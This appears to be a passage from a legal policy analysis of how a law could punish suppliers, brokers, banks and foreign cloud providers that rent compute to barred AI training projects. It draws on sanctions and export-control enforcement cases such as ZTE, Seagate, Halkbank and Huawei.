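The facilitation ban best suits a broker who introduces the laboratory to the reseller for a 2% fee, because he provides no compute and may leave before the contract is signed. His lawyer would argue that the "transaction" used to set the penalty is his $86,400 fee. Twice the fee is only $172,800, so the maximum under IEEPA would be the fixed $377,700. If the transaction is the rental he arranged, the maximum is $8.64 million. A compute statute should define which transaction counts, and the rental seems the better choice for a broker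 who knew about the laboratory.

### Where should facilitation stop?

A laboratory also needs an office, electricity, credit and legal advice. The Sudan sanctions, which OFAC has since repealed, broadly banned assisting or supporting trade with Sudan but exempted purely clerical and reporting work. TURBOFAC reproduces an example in which an American company could report on a subsidiary's trade with Sudan but could not finance or insure it. The exemption was sensible, but a compute law would need a broader one, because selling electricity to a laboratory is not clerical work.

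A better limit would be to punish only people who know about the barred project and give help specific to its compute, though some cases would still be difficult.

A data-center operator that leases out a hall with power and cooling for 1,000 chips is a supplier, and should be liable as one if it knows about the forbidden run. The landlord of the shell company's office should not be liable. The laboratory could replace a desk and a mailbox in an afternoon, and punishing the landlord would achieve little except to make landlords wary of AI companies.

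**A power company.** The rented chips draw roughly 1.5 megawatts, or about 3,200 megawatt-hours over 90 days, worth perhaps $260,000. The training can't happen without that electricity, but utilities generally have a legal duty to serve anyone who pays, so it makes more sense to let officials order a disconnection and penalize a utility only for ignoring the order. A firm that builds a gas plant next to the laboratory's data center under a private contract has no such duty, and could reasonably count as a facilitator if it knows what the plant is for.

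The 2010 Iran wording, "specifically to enable", helps distinguish a bank that lends the reseller $4.32 million for this rental from one that gives a cloud company a general line of credit, which finances no particular rental. The first bank should be liable, but only if it knows about the laboratory. At 10% interest, its loan earns about $106,500 over the 90 days, and a maximum penalty of $8.64 million would be about 80 times as much. If banks could be liable without this knowledge, they might stop lending to small compute resellers, which would hurt honest resellers most.

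OFAC guidance from January 2017 allows American lawyers and compliance staff to advise on whether a proposed deal would be legal, even if they could not take part in it. A compute law needs the same protection, because a reseller who is afraid to ask a lawyer is more likely to break the law. The protection should cover a lawyer who tells the reseller that a laboratory is barred, but not one who knows this and registers a shell company so that the cloud company won't find out.

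## Can the offense reach suppliers in other countries?

The facilitation ban applies to Americans, so a laboratory that can't rent chips from them can try a provider in Malaysia. US law can still reach that provider if its chips depend on American technology, if its payments pass through an American bank, or if its managers ever visit the United States. But a careful provider can avoid some of these links, and other governments dispute that such links give the United States any right to punish foreigners. A treaty requiring each country to punish its own suppliers would be a firmer basis for prosecution, at least among the countries that joined it.

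### The grounds in section 2339B

Section 2339B originally covered only people within the United States or subject to its jurisdiction. Congress removed that limit in 2004 and listed the grounds for jurisdiction in subsection (d). Under the U.S. Code, any one of these is enough:

- The offender is a US national or permanent resident, or a stateless person who usually lives in the United States.
- The offender enters the United States after the crime, willingly or not, even if the whole crime happened abroad.
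- Some part of the crime happens in the United States.
- The crime occurs in or affects interstate or foreign commerce.
- The offender aids or conspires with someone whom the law already reaches on another ground.

In a compute case, the nationality ground would cover an American engineer who runs a data center in Malaysia. It fits people better than companies, so a drafter should add companies organized under US law. The second ground, later presence in the United States, would cover a Malaysian executive who changes planes in Los Angeles two years after the rental. The commerce ground is the broadest, because a large provider has probably bought servers, software or support from an American company, but the parties would argue over how much effect on commerce is enough.

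Section 2339A has no such list. The Congressional Research Service thinks the section probably applies abroad anyway, at least when the underlying terrorist crime does. The activity draft is modeled on section 2339A but creates a new forbidden activity, so it needs its own clause on jurisdiction. Without one, a court would presume that Congress meant the crime to apply only in the United States.

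### Foreigners who cause Americans to violate sanctions

IEEPA sanctions bind US persons, meaning citizens and permanent residents anywhere, everyone in the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. Separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries are usually exempt, although the Iran and Cuba programs cover them too. A compute law should also cover foreign subsidiaries, because otherwise an American cloud company could serve a prohibited laboratory through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

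Other foreigners come within IEEPA mainly by causing a US person to commit a violation, even if the US person is innocent. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), from the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice, gives several examples. A Dubai subsidiary of the engineering group Alfa Laval paid $415,695 after it helped trick an American company into exporting tank-cleaning equipment to Iran by naming a Dubai firm as the end user. A foreign reseller who lied to a Virginia cloud company about its client would be in much the same position. Swedbank's Latvian subsidiary paid $3,430,900 because a customer had used its online banking from an internet address in a sanctioned place to send payments through American banks. Cloud companies keep similar records of where their customers log in from.

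The 2017 settlement with CSE TransTel, a Singapore company, extended the reach of U.S. sanctions furthest. TransTel had contracted to install telecommunications equipment for energy projects in Iran. In April 2012 it promised its bank in Singapore in writing that it would not route any Iranian business through the bank, but it broke the promise within two months. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 27, 2017* (2017), TransTel sent its suppliers 104 transfers in U.S. dollars, worth about $11.1 million in total. All of them passed through the United States, and none mentioned Iran. OFAC concluded that TransTel had caused at least six financial institutions to export financial services to Iran. TransTel paid $12,027,066, slightly more than it had transferred and a little under a third of the maximum penalty.

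Akin Gump's *OFAC Pushes New Limits on Jurisdiction of U.S. Sanctions* describes the TransTel case as the first time OFAC had penalized a foreign company other than a bank when dollar payments were the only American link. Export Law Blog objected that some dollar payments can clear in Singapore without an American bank. OFAC says TransTel's payments did go through the United States, so the objection doesn't help TransTel, but it suggests that another company might avoid the American link by clearing its dollar payments in Singapore.

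### Export controls follow the chips

Whether export law applies depends on what the supplier handles, and the supplier's nationality hardly matters. In the three departments' words, "the law follows the goods". A product outside the United States can be subject to the EAR because it came from there, or because controlled American parts and software make up more than 25% of its value (10% for a few destinations, including Iran). It can also be covered by the foreign direct product rule, which matters most for AI chips.

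The rule applies to a product that meets two conditions. The product must be the direct result of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is itself a direct product of that technology or software, and it must be going to a place or party that the rule covers. Nvidia designs the H100 in California and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, in factories full of American equipment, so the chip easily meets the first condition. The version of the rule for advanced chips covers every destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this scope in November 2026. An H100 shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore subject to American export controls even though it never enters the United States.

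U.S. control over the chips does not by itself make a rental illegal, because a rule must also require a license. Current rules require one if a large rental serves a laboratory whose ultimate parent is in China, but not if the parent is in France. Congress could extend the requirement to barred projects in any country, using the same link to the chips. BIS has enforced the foreign direct product rule against Seagate for its sales of foreign-made goods.

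BIS can also issue a temporary denial order without going to court. The order bars a company from sending or receiving goods subject to US export controls. In June 2023 BIS imposed one on the Aratos Group, a network of defense companies in the Netherlands and Greece, for allegedly procuring goods for Russian intelligence. A cloud provider that needs replacement chips and wants next-generation ones might fear such an order more than a fine it could refuse to pay.

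BIS has also published a list of individual aircraft that it believes were flown in violation of its Russia rules, with 184 listed by early 2024. Servicing a listed aircraft without permission is a violation. BIS could similarly list the serial numbers of servers that a provider had used for a barred project. Repair firms and secondhand buyers would then have reason to avoid those machines, even if the provider ignored the US government.

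### Secondary sanctions and the Atilla case

Some foreign suppliers have no American link that a prosecutor could use. Secondary sanctions can still deter them, because a foreigner who deals with a sanctioned party may lose access to American banks or markets. OFAC can also add foreigners to its sanctions lists for giving a sanctioned party "technological support", a phrase that fits renting out chips well. Neither measure requires the foreigner to have broken American law.

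Prosecutors tried to blur that distinction in the case of Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager of Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank. The bank held the oil revenue of Iran's central bank and national oil company, which sanctions allowed Iran to use only for limited purposes. Atilla and Reza Zarrab, a gold trader and major client, disguised payments for Iran as permitted private trade and food purchases. Atilla also lied to Treasury officials about what the bank was doing. A New York jury convicted him in 2018 on five of six counts, and he served a 32-month sentence.

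In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Atilla* (2020), Judge Richard Sullivan held that the trial judge was wrong to tell jurors they could convict Atilla under IEEPA for conspiring to avoid sanctions that the Treasury might later impose on Halkbank. The rules forbade transactions that evade or avoid "any of the prohibitions", and there was no prohibition on Halkbank's American accounts because the Treasury never imposed one. The government argued that "avoid" must mean preventing something from happening, since otherwise it added nothing to "evade". Sullivan replied that the two words formed a single phrase, like "null and void".

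The judges upheld Atilla's conviction because the scheme had also sent dollars through American banks on Iran's behalf, which violated an existing ban. He claimed not to have known that American banks would be involved. The judges thought jurors could infer that he knew, because he ran the bank's international business and had told Treasury officials that Halkbank refused to make dollar transfers involving Iran. They also upheld his conviction for conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the Treasury through deceit.

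Suppose the United States threatens to cut off any foreign provider that serves the laboratory. A Malaysian company does not violate IEEPA merely by hiding its rental to the laboratory to escape that threat. But if its managers agree to lie about the rental to American officials who are investigating it, they may have conspired to defraud the United States. To make the rental itself a crime, Congress must forbid it in advance, since a threat of future sanctions isn't enough.

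### What happened to Halkbank

In 2019 prosecutors also charged Halkbank, accusing it of secretly moving $20 billion in restricted Iranian funds. The bank pleaded not guilty and argued that a company owned by a foreign state was immune from prosecution. It lost that argument, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court let the case proceed.

The case never reached a jury. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop it if Halkbank avoided transactions that benefit Iran and let a monitor review its compliance. The bank paid nothing and admitted no crime, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026). Judge Richard Berman dismissed the charges on June 17. Prosecutors had asked for a permanent dismissal for reasons that included the release of hostages and efforts to end the conflict in Gaza, according to Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss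 fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026). Bloss and Hall (2026) reported in *Sanctions Evader Zarrab Avoids Prison After Aiding U.S. Prosecutors* that Zarrab, who had pleaded guilty and testified against Atilla, avoided a prison sentence in July.

Halkbank's deputy manager went to prison, but the state-owned bank paid no penalty. Lafarge, a private company, had paid $777.78 million. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and the Halkbank agreement may have done more to curb Iran's access to money than a conviction would have. But a government that owns a data center, or badly wants one, can bargain on its behalf in ways that an ordinary defendant cannot. The countries where barred projects would most like to rent compute may well be those that have put public money into AI.

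### A provider in Malaysia

Suppose the provider in the invented rental is a Malaysian company with 1,000 chips in Malaysia and no American owners or staff. It knows that its real customer is the barred laboratory. Whether US law reaches the company depends on the chips, the payments and where its managers travel:

| The provider's link to the United States | Existing US law | A compute law with section 2339B's grounds |
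|---|---|---|
| H100 chips, payment in ringgit | The provider needs an export license if the laboratory's ultimate parent is in China | Probably covers the rental, as affecting commerce |
| No American technology in the chips, payment in dollars through New York | IEEPA applies if the laboratory is under sanctions | Probably covers the rental, as affecting commerce |
| Neither | No violation, though secondary sanctions are possible | Covers people who later enter the United States or who conspire with someone the law reaches |

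A foreign provider would find it hard to avoid using chips that link it to the United States. It could replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that those were probably made with American software or equipment in violation of its rules, so using them anywhere might also be a violation. To avoid the link, the provider would need chips made without controlled American technology at any stage, and few chips that could train a large model currently meet that condition. A compute statute should therefore name chips subject to the Export Administration Regulations as a ground for jurisdiction, which would be clearer than an effect on commerce.

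The link through dollar payments is easier to avoid. If the reseller sends $4.32 million through a New York bank, OFAC could say that the provider helped cause the bank's violation by billing in dollars. A penalty in the same proportion to the payments as TransTel's would be about $4.7 million. But the provider could bill in ringgit, or the reseller could open an account at the provider's own bank, which could move the dollars between the two accounts without involving anyone in New York. A criminal case would also be harder than the one against Atilla, an expert in international banking, because a sales manager at a data center may not know how a dollar payment clears.

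If the supply involved no American chips or dollars, the laboratory could finish its 90 days while prosecutors waited for a suspect to travel. Waiting can work, as it did when US agents arrested Zarrab in Miami and Atilla in New York, but it punishes people after the event and does nothing to stop the chips on day 41. Executives who learn of the charges can also stay at home, as two of the defendants in the Super Micro case appear to have done.

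### Objections from other governments

International law generally lets a country make rules for its own territory and citizens, and for some acts abroad that threaten its security or have substantial effects at home. Jurisdiction based on where a chip's technology came from is much more controversial. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Communities protested that goods and technology have no nationality, several governments told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan dropped the controls within months.

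The United States would have a better case for applying its law to foreign suppliers of a dangerous AI project than it had for foreign suppliers of a pipeline, because a country may punish serious threats to its own security wherever they arise. But any other country could use the same argument. China could claim the right to prosecute a Virginia company for supplying a laboratory in California, just as the United States might prosecute a Malaysian company for supplying one in Shanghai.

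Congress can override these objections in American courts by writing the statute clearly enough, although some appeals courts also ask whether the defendant has enough connection to the United States for a trial to be fair. Congress can't override them in Malaysia, whose extradition treaty with the United States covers only conduct that both countries punish with more than a year in prison. If Malaysia has no law against supplying barred projects, the treaty doesn't require it to hand over the provider's managers for doing so.

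In 2008, American agents posing as members of the FARC, a Colombian rebel group on the US terrorist list, offered to buy weapons from the arms dealer Viktor Bout in Bangkok. A Thai court refused to extradite him, partly because Thailand didn't regard the FARC as a terrorist group. An appeals court reversed that decision a year later, and a New York jury then convicted him of conspiring to kill Americans and to support the FARC.

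### Laws that forbid compliance

Some governments go further and punish companies for obeying American sanctions. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the US laws listed in its annex, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran, unless the European Commission gives permission. The statute would apply to an American compute law only if the EU added that law to the annex.

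In the leading case, which involved a service much like cloud computing, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank, Bank Melli, after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a company need not give a reason for ending such a contract. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying the listed sanctions, it must prove that it wasn't. If it can't, a court can restore the contract unless that would cause the company disproportionate loss. A European cloud provider that cut off a laboratory on day 40 could face a similar lawsuit if its own government disagreed with the American ban.

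China has made its rules much stronger in the past two years. It adopted rules on blocking foreign measures and a law against foreign sanctions in 2021, and added detailed regulations under that law in 2025. Two more decrees in April 2026 introduced criminal liability and let the Ministry of Justice investigate and designate improper foreign measures, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). The broad definition of these measures covers foreign actions that violate international law and harm China's interests or the lawful rights of its citizens and organizations, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

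China has begun to use both its old rules and its new ones. On May 2 the Commerce Ministry used the 2021 blocking rules to issue an order against US sanctions over Iranian oil, apparently China's first formal blocking order, according to Conventus Law (2026). The first action under the April decrees came on May 15, when the Justice Ministry forbade anyone to help with a European Commission investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese company, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The November 2026 rule on remote access targets companies headquartered in China, so it looks like an obvious candidate for a similar order. The US might then penalize a Malaysian provider with a subsidiary in Shenzhen for continuing to rent to such a company, and China might penalize it for stopping.

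A compute law can reduce this conflict but not remove it. The law could let a provider apply for a temporary license when a foreign order forbids the provider to cut off a customer, on condition that the provider reports the rental and adds no chips. Without these conditions, every barred laboratory would ask its own government for such an order.

### A treaty in place of long-distance jurisdiction

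The November rule already pressures governments as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security says Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status under US export rules. These threats may get Malaysia's cooperation, but only while it needs American chips or markets.

The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1999, offers a different model. It obliges each member country to make it a crime to willfully provide or collect funds, intending or knowing that they will be used for terrorism. Members must punish the crime when it happens on their territory or when their own nationals commit it, and they must be able to hold companies liable. A member country where a suspect is found must either extradite the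 suspect or send the case to its own prosecutors. It can't refuse extradition by calling the crime political.

Congress implemented the convention in section 2339C. Under that section, financing terrorism is a crime even if nobody uses the money for an attack, and American courts can try a foreigner for doing it abroad if he is later found in the United States. Section 2339B has a similar jurisdiction rule, but the one in section 2339C is easier to defend when both countries have agreed to the same rule.

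Under a compute treaty built this way, Malaysia would have to forbid supplying the training run, and its police could go to the data center and shut down the chips. It wouldn't matter who designed the chips or which currency the customer paid in. If a manager fled to Japan and Japan had joined the treaty, it would have to extradite him or put the case before its own prosecutors. He could no longer argue that his conduct was legal at home, the defense that makes ordinary extradition so doubtful.

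The drafters of a compute treaty would need to define compute carefully. In *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024), the International Court of Justice read "funds" in the 1999 terrorist-financing convention as resources valued for their monetary worth, which excluded weapons and training camps supplied to armed groups. For the same reason, chip time that a laboratory uses to train a model would probably not count as funds. The court had decided in 2019 that the convention does not cover financing by a state itself, although members must act against officials who finance terrorism. A compute treaty should expressly cover state-owned providers and bind governments themselves, since governments could run some of the largest barred projects.

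The convention depends on each government to enforce its own laws. A country that won't extradite a suspect must submit the case to its prosecutors, but they can decline to bring charges if they honestly think the evidence is weak. In the same 2024 judgment, the court found that Russia had failed to investigate alleged financiers whom Ukraine had identified, yet it awarded Ukraine no compensation. A government that wanted to protect its own laboratory could draw out a half-hearted investigation until after a training run had finished. Inspectors with a right to visit data centers would do more to address this problem than any extradition clause.

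Countries that never join would also remain a problem, and the United States would still need its control over chips to deal with them. That control would look less like an American claim to govern everyone if treaty members used it together against outsiders. But governments may not sign until something frightens them. The terrorism convention needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had four by September 11, 2001, almost two years after its adoption. It took effect the following April.

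## What do the ZTE, Huawei and Seagate cases show about punishing hardware companies?

The United States can fine a foreign supplier, or it can stop other companies from selling that supplier the American parts it needs. The cases against ZTE, Huawei and Seagate suggest that losing the parts hurts a supplier much more than a fine, but that a president may trade such a ban away within weeks. Hiding a sale also seems to matter more than its size. Seagate openly sold Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of disk drives and faced no criminal charge, while ZTE pleaded guilty over about $32 million of American goods that it had worked hard to hide.

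### ZTE's guilty plea

ZTE is a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Between January 2010 and January 2016, it shipped American goods to Iran without licenses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. The goods went into telephone networks that ZTE was building under two contracts, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

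ZTE planned to hide its connection to the American parts by having a company called Beijing 8 Star buy them. ZTE funded and controlled 8 Star, which had never bought or shipped anything. In September 2011 four senior managers signed a memo proposing more of these "isolation companies". The shell company in the invented rental has a similar purpose, but it hides the buyer, whereas ZTE was hiding the seller.

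ZTE paused the shipments after Reuters reported on its Iranian business in March 2012, but had resumed business with Iran by November 2013, during a grand jury investigation. It assigned a team of about 13 employees to remove the new sales from its databases, and set the team's emails to delete automatically every night. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, each member of the team had to sign a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, or about $150,000. ZTE also lied to its outside lawyers, who unknowingly passed the lies to investigators.

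ZTE eventually admitted 380 violations of the EAR. Of these, 283 were shipments to North Korea, 96 were attempts to mislead or obstruct investigators, and one was the overall conspiracy.

Restricted access to American components, rather than a fine, led ZTE to negotiate. The Commerce Department imposed the restriction in March 2016, and the company then came forward, according to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*. A year later ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA, obstructing justice and making a false statement. It paid $892 million to the Justice, Commerce and Treasury departments. BIS suspended another $300 million, which ZTE would owe if it broke the agreement, bringing the total to $1.19 billion.

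The criminal part was a $143.5 million forfeiture and a fine of exactly twice that amount. The fine was far above IEEPA's $1 million limit, so prosecutors presumably used the separate statute that allows fines of twice the gain. A compute law could rely on the same statute, but writing the multiple into the offense would be simpler.

### The 89-day ban

ZTE's settlement also included a suspended seven-year denial order, which works like probation. Like the temporary order against the Aratos Group, it would bar ZTE from sending or receiving goods subject to the EAR and bar others from servicing the goods ZTE already had. Suppliers to a company on the Entity List can apply for a license, whereas a denial order is close to a complete ban. BIS can also impose denial orders after certain criminal convictions or as a penalty in a civil case.

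ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined or would soon discipline 39 employees for their part in the scheme. In February 2018 BIS asked for evidence, including details of their pay. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand. All but one of these employees had received their 2016 bonuses. On April 15 BIS activated the ban.

ZTE argued that it would not have risked a ban that would "effectively destroy" it just to avoid sending some letters and trimming some bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken foolish risks throughout the investigation. It also reasoned that if paying $892 million hadn't made the company honest, paying another $300 million probably wouldn't either.

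The people at ZTE who would have had to punish their colleagues gained nothing by doing so, and the shareholders would pay if the government found out that the punishments hadn't happened. Raising the company's penalty doesn't fix that. A compute law should require a named executive to sign any promise to punish employees, and should penalize that executive personally if the promise is false.

The case was also unusually easy to prove, because BIS needed only ZTE's pay records and admissions and didn't have to show a new shipment to Iran. Regulators could similarly require a cloud company on probation to certify every month that it had stopped serving a barred laboratory, and a false certificate would be enough to trigger the suspended penalty.

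On May 13 President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were "working together" to get ZTE back into business, as the Benton Institute's *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE* recounts. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, and agreed to replace its board and senior leadership and to fund a team of American compliance officers for ten years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the ban on July 13, after 89 days, but left a suspended ten-year ban in place.

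Bloomberg estimated that those 89 days cost ZTE more than $3 billion, according to Android Central's *U.S. government signs an agreement with ZTE to lift export ban*. That is well above the $1.89 billion in penalties ZTE had paid by then.

### Seagate's reading of the product rule

Seagate is an American company that makes disk drives, many of them in Asia. In August 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover more foreign-made goods sold to Huawei. The only two other companies that made disk drives stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate said publicly that it saw no need to stop.

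BIS alleged that Seagate then supplied Huawei with about 7.4 million drives on 429 occasions, according to JD Supra. The sales lasted until September 2021 and totaled more than $1.1 billion, as Asadria's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Penalty* reports. With its competitors no longer selling to Huawei, Seagate also won a long-term contract as the company's "Key Strategic Supplier".

Seagate and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagreed about which factory equipment counted under the law. Seagate considered only the last stage of making a drive, while BIS considered the whole process, in which Seagate had used equipment that was itself a product of American technology. No court settled the question, because Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million, which BIS called its largest standalone administrative penalty. BIS also imposed audits and a suspended five-year denial order.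 Seagate admitted the conduct that BIS had alleged, according to Thompson Hine (2023), although its chief executive, Dave Mosley, said the company had believed it was complying with the law.

Seagate's penalty works out to about $40 for each $149 drive. BIS estimated the penalty at roughly twice Seagate's profit on the sales, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*. Seagate could pay in quarterly installments of $15 million over five years, which at 5% interest reduces the penalty's present value to about $264 million.

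Seagate sold openly, so it was betting on its interpretation of the rule, not on escaping BIS's notice. If a company expects to keep its profit when it is right and pay a penalty of twice that profit when it is wrong, the bet is worth making whenever it thinks it is more likely to be right than wrong. Seagate may not have reasoned this way, but another company could.

A cloud company could make a similar bet by announcing that a ban on "training" covers only the final training run and renting out 1,000 chips for the earlier stages. A compute law could discourage this by requiring suppliers to ask the agency before relying on a doubtful interpretation, with a higher civil penalty for those that don't. The agency would have to answer quickly, or honest companies would lose customers while they waited.

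### Cadence and Applied Materials

Cadence, a California company that makes chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to violate export controls. Between 2015 and 2021 it had supplied about $45 million of hardware, software and design technology to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the Entity List because of supercomputers that US officials believed supported nuclear weapons work. Cadence's staff in China dealt with the university under the name Central South CAD Center. A sales manager told colleagues to use that name in English and to write the real one only in Chinese characters. Cadence agreed to pay about $141 million in criminal and civil penalties.

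In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay BIS about $252 million. BIS said the company had sent ion implanters to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to SMIC, China's largest chip maker, without the licenses required because SMIC was on the Entity List. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the transaction's value of about $126 million, and the company faced no criminal charge.

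### Huawei's conviction

Canadian police detained Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018 on a US warrant. Prosecutors accused Huawei of controlling Skycom, a Hong Kong company that did business in Iran, and of lying to banks about this. They said Skycom had benefited from more than $100 million in transfers through the US financial system, according to techpartner.news' *Huawei must face US criminal charges, judge rules*. As in the TransTel case, the conduct was connected to the United States through banks.

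Meng admitted deceiving HSBC about Huawei's Iranian business when she signed a deferred prosecution agreement in September 2021 (Law360's *USA v. Huawei Technologies Co., LTD* gives the date). Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend a case and drop it if the defendant keeps to the terms. She flew home to China, which released two Canadians it was holding, and the United States later dropped her case.

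The case against Huawei continued. In February 2020 prosecutors had added charges of racketeering and stealing trade secrets, and allegations about North Korea. The trial began on September 9, 2026. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, argued that prosecutors had built their case from bad behavior by a few of the company's roughly 200,000 employees (Neumeister, 2026, *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York*). Huawei also argued that the banks had known about its business in Iran.

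On November 24 the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts and acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). The convictions covered sanctions violations, bank fraud and trade secrets. Huawei plans to appeal. The Dispute Index's *Huawei's US conviction* (2026) gives the sentencing date as September 14, 2027, nearly nine years after Meng's arrest. Huawei could owe billions of dollars, but the sentence will also cover fraud and stolen secrets, so it will be a poor guide to the usual penalty for sanctions violations.

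Seagate, by comparison, settled 19 months after its last illegal sale. Even that is much too slow to stop a 90-day rental.

### What made a case criminal

Concealment separates the companies that faced criminal charges from those that didn't. This is expected because prosecutors must prove willfulness, and people rarely hide what they believe is legal. ZTE's managers had signed a memo about evading US law, and Cadence's staff used an alias for a listed university. Seagate, which was not criminally charged, told the public what it was doing.

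Legal advice could help or hurt a company's defense. Seagate's narrow interpretation of the rule was wrong according to BIS, but it would have given the company a defense against a criminal charge. ZTE's legal department had drafted the 2011 memo, so the memo became evidence that the company knew the law.

Profit does little to explain which companies were charged, because Seagate made by far the largest sales and was not charged. Nationality doesn't explain it well either, since Cadence was charged and is American, like Seagate. Cooperation may have mattered, and ZTE cooperated very poorly, resuming its sales during the investigation. But there are too few cases to separate the effect of cooperation from that of concealment.

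In the hypothetical rental, the pattern favors prosecuting the reseller who kept the laboratory's name off the paperwork. The cloud company would face a greater risk of prosecution if its staff had used a code name for the client.

### Penalties measured against sales

The table compares what each company paid with the value of the goods at issue. The last column applies each company's ratio to the $4.32 million rental.

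| Company | Type of case | Goods at issue | Paid | Ratio | Equivalent for the rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE (2017) | Criminal and civil | $32 million | $892 million | 28 | $120 million |
| Cadence (2025) | Criminal and civil | $45 million | $141 million | 3.1 | $13.4 million |
| Applied Materials (2026) | Civil | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 | $8.64 million |
| Seagate (2023) | Civil | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | $1.18 million |

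Comparing ZTE's penalty with the $32 million value of the American parts alone overstates how harsh it was, because the contracts were worth far more. If the $143.5 million forfeiture reflects what ZTE gained, the company paid about six times its gain.

Seagate's ratio is the troubling one because it produces a penalty of $1.18 million, barely more than the $1.08 million the cloud company earns from the rental at a 25% profit margin. If caught, the company would be only about $100,000 worse off than if it had refused the customer, and it would come out ahead on average unless the government caught more than nine violations in ten. Both cases were civil, but Applied Materials' penalty was more than seven times as large as Seagate's relative to sales. BIS may have settled for less from Seagate because the product rule was new and its interpretation untested.

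It is hard to tell from these cases how well penalties deter, because companies that obeyed the law don't appear in them. Perhaps the best evidence of deterrence is that Seagate's two competitors stopped selling to Huawei before BIS had fined anyone under the expanded rule. But the alleged diversion of Super Micro servers began after both ZTE's plea and Seagate's settlement.

The verdict may not change much at Huawei. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council pointed out that the company had already kept growing despite years of sanctions (quoted in Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*).

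### When a cutoff stops working

Huawei's history also shows that the effect of a supply cutoff can weaken over time. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019 and tightened the product rule twice in 2020, which cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese factories that made its best chips. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, but by 2024 it had recovered most of the loss. Huawei now makes AI chips of its own. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) describes them as an important Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

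Huawei had a large home market, its own chip designers and a government that badly wanted it to succeed. A mid-sized cloud provider in Malaysia has none of these, and a ban on American chips might put it out of business. A cutoff would probably work well against companies like that, but only for a few years against a national champion like Huawei.

ZTE was almost as vulnerable as the Malaysian provider, but it survived because of politics. Lifting the ban was a key demand of the Chinese government during trade talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE* (2018). Lincoln Daily News reported that Senator Marco Rubio criticized the decision to lift the ban. The Senate voted to restore it, but Congress dropped that provision from the final bill.

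The Commerce Department called the new terms the harshest ever imposed in such a case (*Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). That's a fair defense of the deal, since ZTE paid another $1 billion and lost its leadership. But other companies could also conclude that a seven-year ban may last three months if their government cares enough. Meng's release and the dropped case against Halkbank support the same conclusion. Huawei's trial is a partial exception. It reached a verdict even though it overlapped with a summit between Trump and Xi, but the two governments still have until September to bargain over the sentence.

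A full denial order is hard to keep in force partly because it is so severe. The order against ZTE threatened the company's existence and deprived its American suppliers of a large customer. A narrower ban would be easier to maintain. For a cloud provider, it could forbid additional chips but allow repairs to the ones that serve hospitals and banks. Congress could also require a public finding, before anyone lifts the ban, that the provider has stopped supplying the barred project. A president could still make a deal, but would have to say whether the training had ended.

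### Why a cloud company is different

Each of these companies knew who its customer was. ZTE and Cadence hid their customers' identities, while Huawei and SMIC bought from Seagate and Applied Materials under their own names. So the cases don't show how to punish a cloud company that rented to a convincing shell company.

The evidence would also be different for rented compute. ZTE left the American parts off its customs forms but listed them on packing lists inside the containers, where an inspector could have found them. With rented compute, there is no shipment to inspect, and most of the evidence is in the cloud company's own logs, which a team like ZTE's could erase.

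A denial order would also work badly against a provider that already has its chips. ZTE needed American parts for every phone it built, so the ban shut down its main business within weeks. Suppose a foreign cloud provider replaces a fifth of its chips each year. An 89-day ban would leave it about 5% short, and its customers might not notice. An American provider that buys chips in Virginia and rents them out there could avoid even that shortage, because the order covers exports.

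To threaten a cloud company the way BIS threatened ZTE, officials would need the power to suspend its right to rent out compute. They could do this if the law required a license for large rentals, say those above 500 chips. A suspension would take effect the day officials issued it, no matter how many chips the company had in stock.

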